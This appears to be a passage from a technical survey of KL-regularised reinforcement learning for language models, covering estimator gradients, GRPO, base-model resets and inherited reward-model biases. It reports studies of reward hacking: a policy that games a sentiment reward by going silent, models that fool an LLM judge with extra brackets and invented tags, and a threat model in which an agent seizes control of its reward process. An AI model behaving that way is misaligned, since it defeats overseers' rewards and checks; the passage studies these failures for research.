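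The agent could imitate people without penalty until a simple unprecedented event occurs, and then pursue the reward. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy can stay within the KL limit, but not that training would find one. The danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the process that assigns the reward. The total divergence allowed matters too. A total of 10 nats is about 14 bits, which is very little for describing an event, a reward and a switch. An agent allowed 10 nats per step for 1,000 steps has 10,000 nats, or more than 14,000 bits. Cohen and colleagues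 therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a chat with a student. The pretrained model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's lines and was also the teacher's base model. A separate program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each chat lasted 256 tokens and had a fixed total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The team built this limit into the policy because they had trouble finding a penalty weight that neither blocked learning nor became irrelevant.

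With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, which the scoring program treated as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget early in the chat to establish this pattern. Each further silence then used little of the budget because the base model gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the chat. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence but couldn't sustain it as reliably.

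GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of chats, and usually preferred the teacher that had moved less far from the base model:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 10 nats | 85% v. 15% | 71% v. 29% |
| Base model v. 20 nats | 89% v. 11% | 96% v. 4% |
| 10 nats v. 20 nats | 82% v. 18% | 86% v. 14% |

The team also doubled the length of the chats while keeping the total budget fixed, which halved the average divergence per token. Silent replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

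Cohen and colleagues use the bound for a single outcome to argue that the teacher was further from real people than from the base model. If a policy is within 10 nats of another and makes an outcome certain, that outcome must have a probability of at least 1 in 22,000 under the other policy. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering friendly remarks with silence. This is a guess about the training data, and the teacher with 10 nats was silent only some of the time.

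The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can find simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem is about policies that are simple because they pursue the reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. The results come from six training runs on one artificial task, after the team discarded a seventh run that had learned too little. The base model was also only pretrained, whereas most reward training starts from an instruction-tuned model, which may give such silences much less probability.

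### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps the hypotheses about people's behaviour that the data best support. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

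Suppose three hypotheses remain, and they give action A probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70%, and action B probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%. The imitator chooses A 50% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If any of the hypotheses gives zero probability to people taking an action, the imitator never takes it.

As long as the true description of people's behaviour is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from people, so a limit on the first also holds for the second. Under the theory's assumptions, the chance that the true description ever drops out of the set can be made arbitrarily small. Requests for help also become rare over time.

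This imitator has the guarantee that ordinary imitation lacks, but nobody knows how to compute it at the scale of a language model. It would also need people available to answer its requests, and a policy tied closely to human behaviour might not be able to use methods that people would never try. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models could approximate the set of hypotheses. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include the one hypothesis that would rule out the harmful action.

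## How real training departs from the formula

In the Apple team's experiments, the trained models achieved at most 77% of the reward gain that π* would have achieved, partly because the derivation of π* relies on four assumptions that often fail in practice. It assumes that a network can represent any distribution over responses, that training continues until the objective reaches its maximum, that the base model stays fixed, and that the training program applies the KL penalty that appears in the objective.

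### Shared parameters and unfinished training

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose two prompts each have possible answers A and B, which the base model gives equally often. A's reward is higher than B's by 1 on the first prompt and by 3 on the second. With β = 1, π* gives A 73% of the time on the first prompt and 95% on the second. A network that couldn't tell the prompts apart would have to give A equally often on both, and the best rate would be 88%. Real networks distinguish prompts far better than this, but an update for one prompt still changes the answers to others.

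If a network can't represent π*, the policy it learns can also depend on the training method. Zhang compares two methods that both reach π* if the network can represent it. Maximising the regularised reward minimises KL(π‖π*), while fitting the log-probabilities by least squares minimises an average of the squared log-ratio between π and π*.

Training also tends to stop early. In the small tasks Song and Zhu used to test the formula, eight rounds of training moved the model only as far as one would expect from a penalty about three times as strong.

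### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. A 2020 note by John Schulman, a co-inventor of PPO, describes three common estimators. Write ℓ for the log-ratio log[π(y)/π₀(y)] of a sampled response. The estimators are

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ²/2
- k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

The averages of k1 and k3 over the policy's responses equal the KL divergence exactly, while the average of k2 only approximates it. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative for a single sample, and it usually varies less when the policy is close to the base model. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, InstructGPT used k1, and DeepSeekMath, the model that introduced GRPO, used k3.

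Programs also differ in where they apply the estimate. PPO computes k1 as a plain number and subtracts β times that number from the reward. GRPO adds β times k3 to the loss as a separate term and differentiates that term. The two versions change the parameters in different ways, even though they look interchangeable.

To see why, we can work out the gradient of the KL divergence, written ∇KL, which is the direction of parameter change that increases the divergence fastest. The divergence is the sum of π(y)·ℓ(y) over all responses, so the product rule gives

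∇KL = Σ ∇π(y) · ℓ(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇ℓ(y).

The base model is fixed, so ∇ℓ equals ∇log π, which is ∇π/π. The second sum is therefore Σ ∇π(y), the gradient of the total probability. The total is always one, so this sum is zero. Writing ∇π as π∇log π in the first sum leaves

∇KL = E[ℓ · ∇log π].

Putting k1 in the reward produces this gradient, because reinforcement learning multiplies ∇log π for each sampled response by its reward. When the estimate is a loss term instead, the program treats the sampled responses as fixed and differentiates only the estimate, ignoring that changing the parameters also changes which responses the policy gives. With k1, this leaves only the second sum, which is zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. Differentiating k2 gives the correct term, ℓ · ∇log π, while differentiating k3 gives an incorrect one, (1 − π₀/π) · ∇log π.

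In the earlier two-response example, the base model gives A 90% and B 10%, and the new policy gives each 50%. The last column shows how strongly each estimator, used as a loss, pulls the log odds of B back towards the base model:

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Pull as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
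| Exact KL | | | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Only k2 gets the value wrong, and only k2 gets the gradient right.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers. They also describe a second mistake, which is to ignore that an early token affects which tokens follow it, and so how large the later log-ratios are. Code that does this computes at best part of the gradient. The problem can affect k2 as well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, prove that k2 has the right gradient when the whole response counts as one action, but their proof doesn't cover code that adds up k2 token by token.

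Liu and colleagues also show that k3 gives the wrong gradient weights when used as a loss. If a response has become 1,000 times as likely as under the base model, the correct weight on ∇log π is log 1,000, or 6.9, but k3 gives it a weight of only 0.999. If the response has become one-thousandth as likely, the correct weight is −6.9, but k3 gives −999. The penalty is therefore weak on responses that training has strongly promoted, and it can cause sudden large updates when the policy samples a response that training has suppressed.

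On average, the k3 loss has the same gradient as the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π). GRPO therefore applies roughly the forward-KL penalty discussed earlier, although it uses k3 as an estimator of the reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀).

Several corrections exist. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, multiplies k3 by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Differentiating this ratio adds the missing sum, which makes the gradient unbiased. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one. *EMA Policy Gradient* does this for the most likely tokens and estimates the rest by sampling. The confusion has persisted despite these fixes. In November 2026, *On numerical issues of divergences between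 nearly equal distributions* still warned that an unbiased estimate may have a biased gradient.

### Does the wrong gradient matter?

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with k1 or k3, either in the reward or in the loss, and with β from 0.05 to 1:

| Penalty | What its gradient reduces | Training |
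|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π‖π₀), as intended | stable |
| k1 in the loss | nothing | unstable in some runs |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π₀‖π) | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | KL(π₀‖π), token by token | stable |

The collapse in the third row happens because k3 is never negative. Putting it in the reward penalises a response for being rarer than under the base model as well as for being more common. If the response is already rarer, the penalty makes it rarer still. With k1, a response that has become too rare gets a bonus instead.

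The stable runs with k1 in the loss performed about as well as runs without any penalty, as expected when the gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty even at β = 0.5. In their runs, k2 as a loss kept the policy closer to the base model than k3 did, with less variation in reward and response length.

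k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss, the other stable version. With Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. However, the two versions penalise different divergences, so the same β doesn't restrain the policy equally. Larger values of β lowered the scores of both, so some of the gap could come from a difference in penalty strength. Comparing the versions at equal divergence from the base model would separate this effect from any other advantage of k1 in the reward.

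The penalty can also help when training uses outdated samples. Large training systems often save time by having some machines generate responses with an older copy of the model while others update the current one. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on arithmetic puzzles. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss kept it stable, with β at only 0.005. At that value, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds under π* by e²⁰⁰, so the penalty would barely restrain the final policy, and its benefit must have come from steadying the updates during training.

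### What GRPO converges to

Besides using k3, GRPO changes the reward. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which policies are stationary, meaning that GRPO's update leaves them unchanged. Such a policy satisfies

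π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the average advantage of y in groups sampled from π, minus the mean of this quantity over the policy's responses. The factor 1/(1 − A/β) takes the place of the exponential.

Under GRPO, as under π*, a response that the base model never gives remains impossible, and two responses with equal rewards keep their base ratio. But the size of a reward gap matters much less. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often and β is 0.04, the default in the training library TRL when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. Under π*, the better answer has a probability of 56% if its reward is higher by 0.01, 92% if it is higher by 0.1, and almost 100% if it is higher by 1. Under GRPO with large groups, the probability is 99.96% in all three cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

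The base model's preference also has little influence. With two answers and large groups, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), or 99.84% at β = 0.04, even if the base model gives it only once in a million attempts. If the base model never gives it, the probability stays at zero.

Groups of two behave differently because only the order of the two rewards matters. Suppose the base model is evenly split between answers a and b, and answer a gets the higher noisy reward in 70% of comparisons. At β = 0.04, the policy trained with the k3 penalty gives answer a 95% of the time. With the usual KL penalty, it would give answer a 99.995% of the time. The k3 penalty leaves answer b far more probability, as expected from forward KL.

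Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the gradient of the penalty and no longer dividing by the standard deviation together restore a policy of the exponential form. Correcting only the gradient can introduce multiple optima when groups are large.

The analysis of GRPO leaves out clipping, which limits the size of each update, and applies the KL penalty to whole responses, whereas GRPO applies it to tokens. It also describes a policy that training might take an extremely long time to reach. For example, an answer that appears once in a million attempts would first appear, on average, after about 60,000 groups of 16 attempts.

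### Dropping the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models no longer use the KL penalty. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, was one of the first influential methods to drop it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) also lists GLM-4.5 and recent Olmo models among those trained without the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards, and Kimi among those that kept it for stability. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report describes an intermediate approach, in which the strength of the penalty varies by domain. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better.

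Developers who drop the penalty usually argue that a model has to move far from its base model to learn long reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, argues that this applies mainly to training that starts from a pretrained model. NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason coherently, and found that a small penalty kept its responses varied and its training stable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics questions that was trained without the penalty because the policy and the base model did not fit together in the memory of the developers' two graphics processors.

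How safe it is to drop the penalty depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded them with the correct solution in front of it. The table shows true accuracy on new problems:

| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
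|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty did not help, and it made the smaller model worse. With the judge, training without the penalty left the larger model far less accurate than before. Unregularised models fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

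The gradient penalty (last row) did best in every column without referring to the base model, so the protection can come from something else. It discourages solutions where small changes in the parameters change the reward sharply, on the theory that sharp peaks are often errors in the reward. The team did not tune the strength of either penalty for these tasks, so a better β might narrow the gap between them.

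### Resetting the base model

A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the base model with the current policy. ProRL, the reasoning model discussed earlier, used such resets. *Scaling Up RL* describes the method in detail, with β at 0.0001. Whenever scores on validation problems fell or stopped improving, the developers replaced the base model and reset the optimiser's internal state. The first run became unstable at the end and its scores fell, but after a reset, a second run with the same settings improved again. Later resets coincided with new data, changed rewards or larger groups, so the report can't show how much the resets alone contributed.

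As Song and Zhu showed, k rounds that each reach their optimum with the same reward are equivalent to one round with β/k. If the reward changes between rounds, the rewards add up in the exponent:

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)/β).

The original base model remains a factor in the policy throughout, and so does every earlier reward. If the first round's reward favours long answers by mistake, the bias remains even after the reward is corrected in the second round. To remove it, later rewards have to penalise length by as much as the first one favoured it.

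Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence for an unchanged reward on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a large reward model to measure true quality and trained a smaller one as the proxy. According to the formula, five rounds at β = 0.3 should match a single round at β = 0.06. The proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the share of summaries judged better than the human-written ones from 62% to 78%. Resets also helped two of the other three models and made no real difference to the third.

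No fixed β matched the results with resets, and neither did lowering β step by step. If both procedures had reached their optima, they would have produced the same policy and therefore the same true reward. At least one must have stopped elsewhere, so the result depended on the path of training, which the formula can't describe. The team attributes this to the long rounds between resets, which they think settle in flat regions where the proxy is more accurate.

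Some methods keep updating the base model used in the penalty. In Zhang's method, the penalty is always measured against the checkpoint that generated the data. This limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting point. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar penalty in a GRPO baseline for small models trained from scratch, which have no base model worth preserving. When rewards were rare and came only at the end of a sequence, removing the penalty made the error grow during training.

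### Why the base model matters even without a penalty

Without any penalty, the objective no longer mentions the base model, but training still starts there. Imagine an idealised method in which each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η·r(y)), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to add to one. Each step is the exact optimum of a KL-regularised problem in which the current policy is the base model and the penalty weight is 1/η. After t steps,

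π_t(y) = π₀(y) · exp(ηt · r(y)) / Z_t,

where Z_t makes the probabilities add to one. This is π* with β = 1/(ηt).

Stopping early therefore has the same effect as the penalty. With η = 0.1, ten steps give the policy for β = 1, twenty the policy for β = 0.5, and fifty the policy for β = 0.2. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as ending training sooner. A developer who sets β to zero still sets an effective β by choosing the length of the run.

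The idealised step changes the log odds of two responses by η times their reward gap, however common or rare they are. Sinha and colleagues prove that under ordinary gradient steps on a simple softmax model, the rate of change also depends on the current probabilities. In the three-response example, the reward gap between B and A equals the gap between C and B, so the idealised method would increase both log odds equally fast. Under Sinha and colleagues' formula, the log odds of B over A initially grow at a rate of 0.44, while those of C over B grow at only 0.17, because C is still rare.

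The idealised method raises the probability of a one-in-a-million correct answer as quickly as that of a common one. Gradient steps raise it at a rate proportional to the probability itself, so very slowly for a rare answer, and training from samples doesn't raise it directly until the answer is sampled. Real training can therefore depend more heavily on the base model than the formula implies.

The formula also assumes that η is constant and that responses are independent. GRPO rescales the rewards in every group, so its effective step size varies from prompt to prompt. Because all responses share the model's parameters, making one response more likely can also raise or lower the probability of responses never sampled in training.

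### Staying close and forgetting less

Training that begins at the base model and only reweights its responses should change the model less than training on text from elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal reported this pattern in 2025, finding that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the starting model. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, the closest policy that always solves it is 2.3 nats away in KL divergence. Supervised training on a single expert solution could produce an equally accurate policy that is much further away. If the base model would write that exact text with probability e⁻⁵⁰, a policy that always writes it is 50 nats away.

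Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, offer a theory of why supervised training forgets. In their model, a share w of responses follows an old behaviour and the rest follow a new one. Supervised training on examples of only the new behaviour minimises a loss that, when the two behaviours don't overlap, contains the term

log[1/(1 − w)].

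This term falls from 0.69 at w = 50% to 0.11 at w = 10% and to zero at w = 0. The loss is lowest when the old behaviour is gone, even if the model had learned it perfectly. Mixing old examples into the training data prevents this, and the optimal w then equals the share of old examples in the data.

One analysis treats reinforcement learning as minimising KL(π‖target), where the target contains a share α of the old behaviour. At the optimum, the policy's weight on the old behaviour, w, equals α, so the old behaviour survives. Training on the new behaviour also barely changes the content of the old one, and the change shrinks exponentially as the two become more distinct.

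This comparison is uneven because the target in the second case includes the old behaviour from the start. If the target is π*, how much of the old behaviour it contains depends on the reward. Suppose the base model follows the old behaviour 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the new behaviour and 0 for the old. At β = 0.1, π* keeps the old behaviour only 0.04% of the time. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that a recent method that favours high rewards exponentially can also lose the old behaviour if its KL penalty is too weak. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prevent forgetting when the reward favours the new behaviour over the old.

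Developers usually define forgetting as a loss of skill on prompts outside the training set. The formula predicts no change on those prompts, since no reward applies to them. Any change comes from parameters shared across prompts, so a method that changes the model less on its training prompts is plausibly less likely to harm its performance on others.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

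If training mostly reweights what the base model can already do, a reasoning model's skills should already be present in its base model. Yue and colleagues argued for this view in 2025. In their tests, the trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but their base models solved more when both had many attempts. Wu and colleagues' results also support this view. They compared ProRL with its starting model and found that ProRL solved 48 questions the starting model had not, but lost 175 that it had.

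The 2025 paper *ProRL* disputes this, claiming in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". *Scaling Up RL* reports average gains in single-attempt accuracy of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Such gains can't settle the question, because reweighting produces them too. ProRL raised single-attempt success on graph-colouring puzzles from 12% to 96%, which multiplied the odds of success by about 176. With a reward of 1 for a correct colouring, π* would produce the same rise at β = 0.19, using only colourings that the starting model already gave.

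Success after thousands of attempts is also weak evidence that the base model has an ability. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 2,048 random guesses have an 87% chance of including it. A valid colouring of a large graph is much harder to guess, so success on such tasks is better evidence.

The formula doesn't rule out new abilities, because a language model gives every finite response some probability. The practical limit is whether training can find and reinforce a response that the base model almost never gives. Training on a single prompt can't reinforce a success until one appears among the samples. But because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, training on easier problems can also improve its performance on harder ones. Suppose a problem requires ten independent steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It then solves the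 whole problem about once in ten million attempts, so a success would almost never appear among the samples. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the hard problem 35% of the time without ever having earned a reward on it.

The trained model can solve a problem that its base model could not solve in any realistic number of attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the base model could already perform each step. The losses that Wu and colleagues found are compatible with such gains, because the same training run can teach useful steps and also make some unusual solutions too rare to appear.

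Published comparisons can't measure how often this happens, because even the 8,192 attempts in the largest tests by Wu and colleagues are far too few to detect a one-in-a-million success rate.

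## How the base model's values survive in reward models and trained models

The formula for π* includes the base model as the factor π₀, which a large enough difference in reward can outweigh. The reward can also reflect a base model's influence, because the reward model is usually a converted language model that starts with weights from earlier training, except in its new output layer.

A reward model's scores for responses unlike those that raters compared depend partly on what the model learned in pretraining. It can therefore score "freedom" above "love" even though no rater compared the two.

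### Two routes into the trained policy

Write the learned reward as r_true + b, where r_true reflects what people prefer and b is the part that comes from the language model underneath the reward model. The optimal policy becomes

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp([r_true(x,y) + b(x,y)]/β) / Z(x).

Pretraining now influences the policy through π₀ in the KL term, even if the reward is perfect, and through b in the reward model. Lowering β weakens the first influence, because π₀ counts for less against the reward, and strengthens the second, because b/β grows. It doesn't change the size of b relative to r_true, because β divides both.

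Suppose someone asks for the greatest thing in the world, and the base model answers "love" 80% of the time and "freedom" 20%. People slightly prefer "freedom", with a true reward gap of 0.3, which corresponds to 57% of raters. The table shows how often the trained policy answers "love", depending on how strongly the reward model's inherited bias favours that word:

| Inherited gap in favour of "love" | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
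|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 17% | almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 60% | 0.02% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 92% | 99.999% |

Without an inherited bias, a small β lets the raters' preference override the base model's. If the inherited gap is larger than the true one, as in the last row, a small β makes the policy almost certain to give the answer that most raters rejected.

The policy and the reward model can start from different pretrained models. A developer who trains a Qwen policy against a reward model built on Llama brings some of Llama's preferences into Qwen. If both start from the same pretrained model, the two biases probably favour the same responses and add up. In the special case where b is proportional to log π₀(y|x), it raises the base probabilities to a power above one, as the raters' preference for familiar text does.

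### Ten reward models and two kinds of value

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such biases in ten leading open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Six start from Meta's Llama 3 and four from Google's Gemma 2.

Their method, exhaustive token search, has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply to a question with a one-word answer. This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers with certainty, without sampling. Christian and four co-authors had introduced it in 2025 with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "love", while one built on Llama favoured variants of "freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

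The team measured the difference along two dimensions that psychologists call the Big Two. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends". The team wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computation, they scored 263 words from an expert-made dictionary on these prompts instead of whole vocabularies.

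On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply favoured certain words would rank them highly on both questions.

The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random member of the higher group would score higher than a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily.

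The gap is easier to see among the top answers, which gain the most when β is small. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. Those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so the Llama-based models favour agency only by comparison with the Gemma-based ones.

A second dictionary, based on moral foundations theory, gave less clear results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction, so the reward models may have responded partly to the words themselves.

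Comparing ten finished models can't show that pretraining caused any of this, because the models also differ in developer, training data and size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the language models

Christian and colleagues next computed the probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, give to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and this again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so it predates instruction tuning.

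They also used the implicit reward, which DPO derives from the log-ratio of two policies. Llama wasn't trained from Gemma, but one can still calculate the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama and find the words it scores highest and lowest.

The raw log-ratio is a poor guide because tokens that neither model would ever produce can dominate it. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁹, the log-ratio is 6.9. A sensible word that rises from 20% to 60% has a log-ratio of only 1.1. The team therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

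score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. The sensible word now scores 0.44 and the meaningless token about 0.000000003. As a check, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared this copy with the original, the ten words came out on top.

On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens in the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). The gap generally widened with size, so larger models are no less likely to differ in this way, at least on this one question.

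### How many comparisons remove the bias?

The strongest evidence for the reward-model route comes from reward models that the team trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same human preference comparisons and settings for each, so a systematic difference in scores must come from the underlying language models. In the notation above, the experiment measures the difference between two values of b.

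During training on Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between how Llama and Gemma ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start. It narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. Llama's scores rose for words like "families" and Gemma's rose for words like "choice", so each model moved towards the other.

The team then trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, still differed from the other two after about as many comparisons.

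Yang and others trained another pair of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, on more than 630,000 comparisons, and there was still a large gap between the two. Their training method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might remove more of the bias with the same data.

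These experiments test only the first half of the reward-model route, from language model to reward model. The team trained no policies on these rewards, so the second half, from reward model to policy, is still an inference from the formula. The team also reported ranks, whereas the formula depends on the size of b relative to β. A reward difference of 0.01 could move a word many places in the ranking and still have little effect on the policy at β = 0.1.

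The answers were also very short. In the 2025 work, searches for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens gave similar results, but a reward model might score a full paragraph about freedom quite differently from the single word "freedom". The study covers only three model families, and the controlled runs used models of 2 to 3 billion parameters.

Other biases depend on the underlying language model too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of which share a training pipeline but start from different language models. The reward models systematically scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the style of particular language models. The paper also cites a finding by Malik and others that reward models rank responses from their own model family slightly higher. Removing a single direction from the network's internal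 activations reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but not the sensitivity to model style, so that part of b may be hard to correct after training.

Testing whether a reward model's bias carries over to the policy requires changing the reward model and holding everything else fixed. *BiasReducer* (2026) does this by training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B policies with GRPO, once with a reward model's original output layer and once with an edited one, using the same starting weights, prompts and KL penalty. It measures verbosity, unsupported confidence and sycophancy, so it tests the step from reward model to policy for biases other than agency and communion.

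### Two base models under one reward model

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead compared different base models under the same reward. They studied the conflict between honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

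The team fitted a model from cognitive science to these choices. It has three weights: one for conveying the truth, one for making the listener feel good, and one for giving the impression the speaker wants to give. A fourth number, φ, describes that impression, from purely kind (0) to purely informative (1).

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the feedback datasets UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in all. Each run began with supervised training on the preferred responses, and the researchers tracked the weights through the preference training that followed.

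The largest shifts came in the first quarter of this training. UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on information, and HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness. But with both datasets and both algorithms, Qwen still put more weight on information than Llama did, and less on how the speaker comes across. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model may matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm.

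An inherited reward bias can't explain this gap. DPO uses no separate reward model, and all the PPO runs used ArmoRM, so b was identical for Qwen and Llama. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 and was one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested. If its inherited bias had dominated, Qwen should have ended up close to Llama.

Qwen and Llama did end up close on one measure under PPO, where φ settled at about 0.7 in all four combinations. Under DPO, φ was nearly 1 for Qwen and lower for Llama. A shared reward model can therefore make different base models converge on some values but not on others.

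The experiment rules out the reward model as the source of the remaining gap, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. The team did not vary β or remove the penalty, and a single pass through the data may have been too short to move either model far from its starting point. The comparison between base model and data is also uneven, because the PPO runs used ArmoRM as the reward model for every dataset. Both models had also already been instruction-tuned by their developers, so the gap may not come from pretraining.

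To separate the two routes, a study would need to train at least two base models with each of at least two reward models, built on the same two families, at several values of β. The KL route would produce a difference between base models that shrinks as β falls, and the reward-model route would produce a difference between reward models that grows as β falls. No study in this section has that design.

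### Swapping the training data between models

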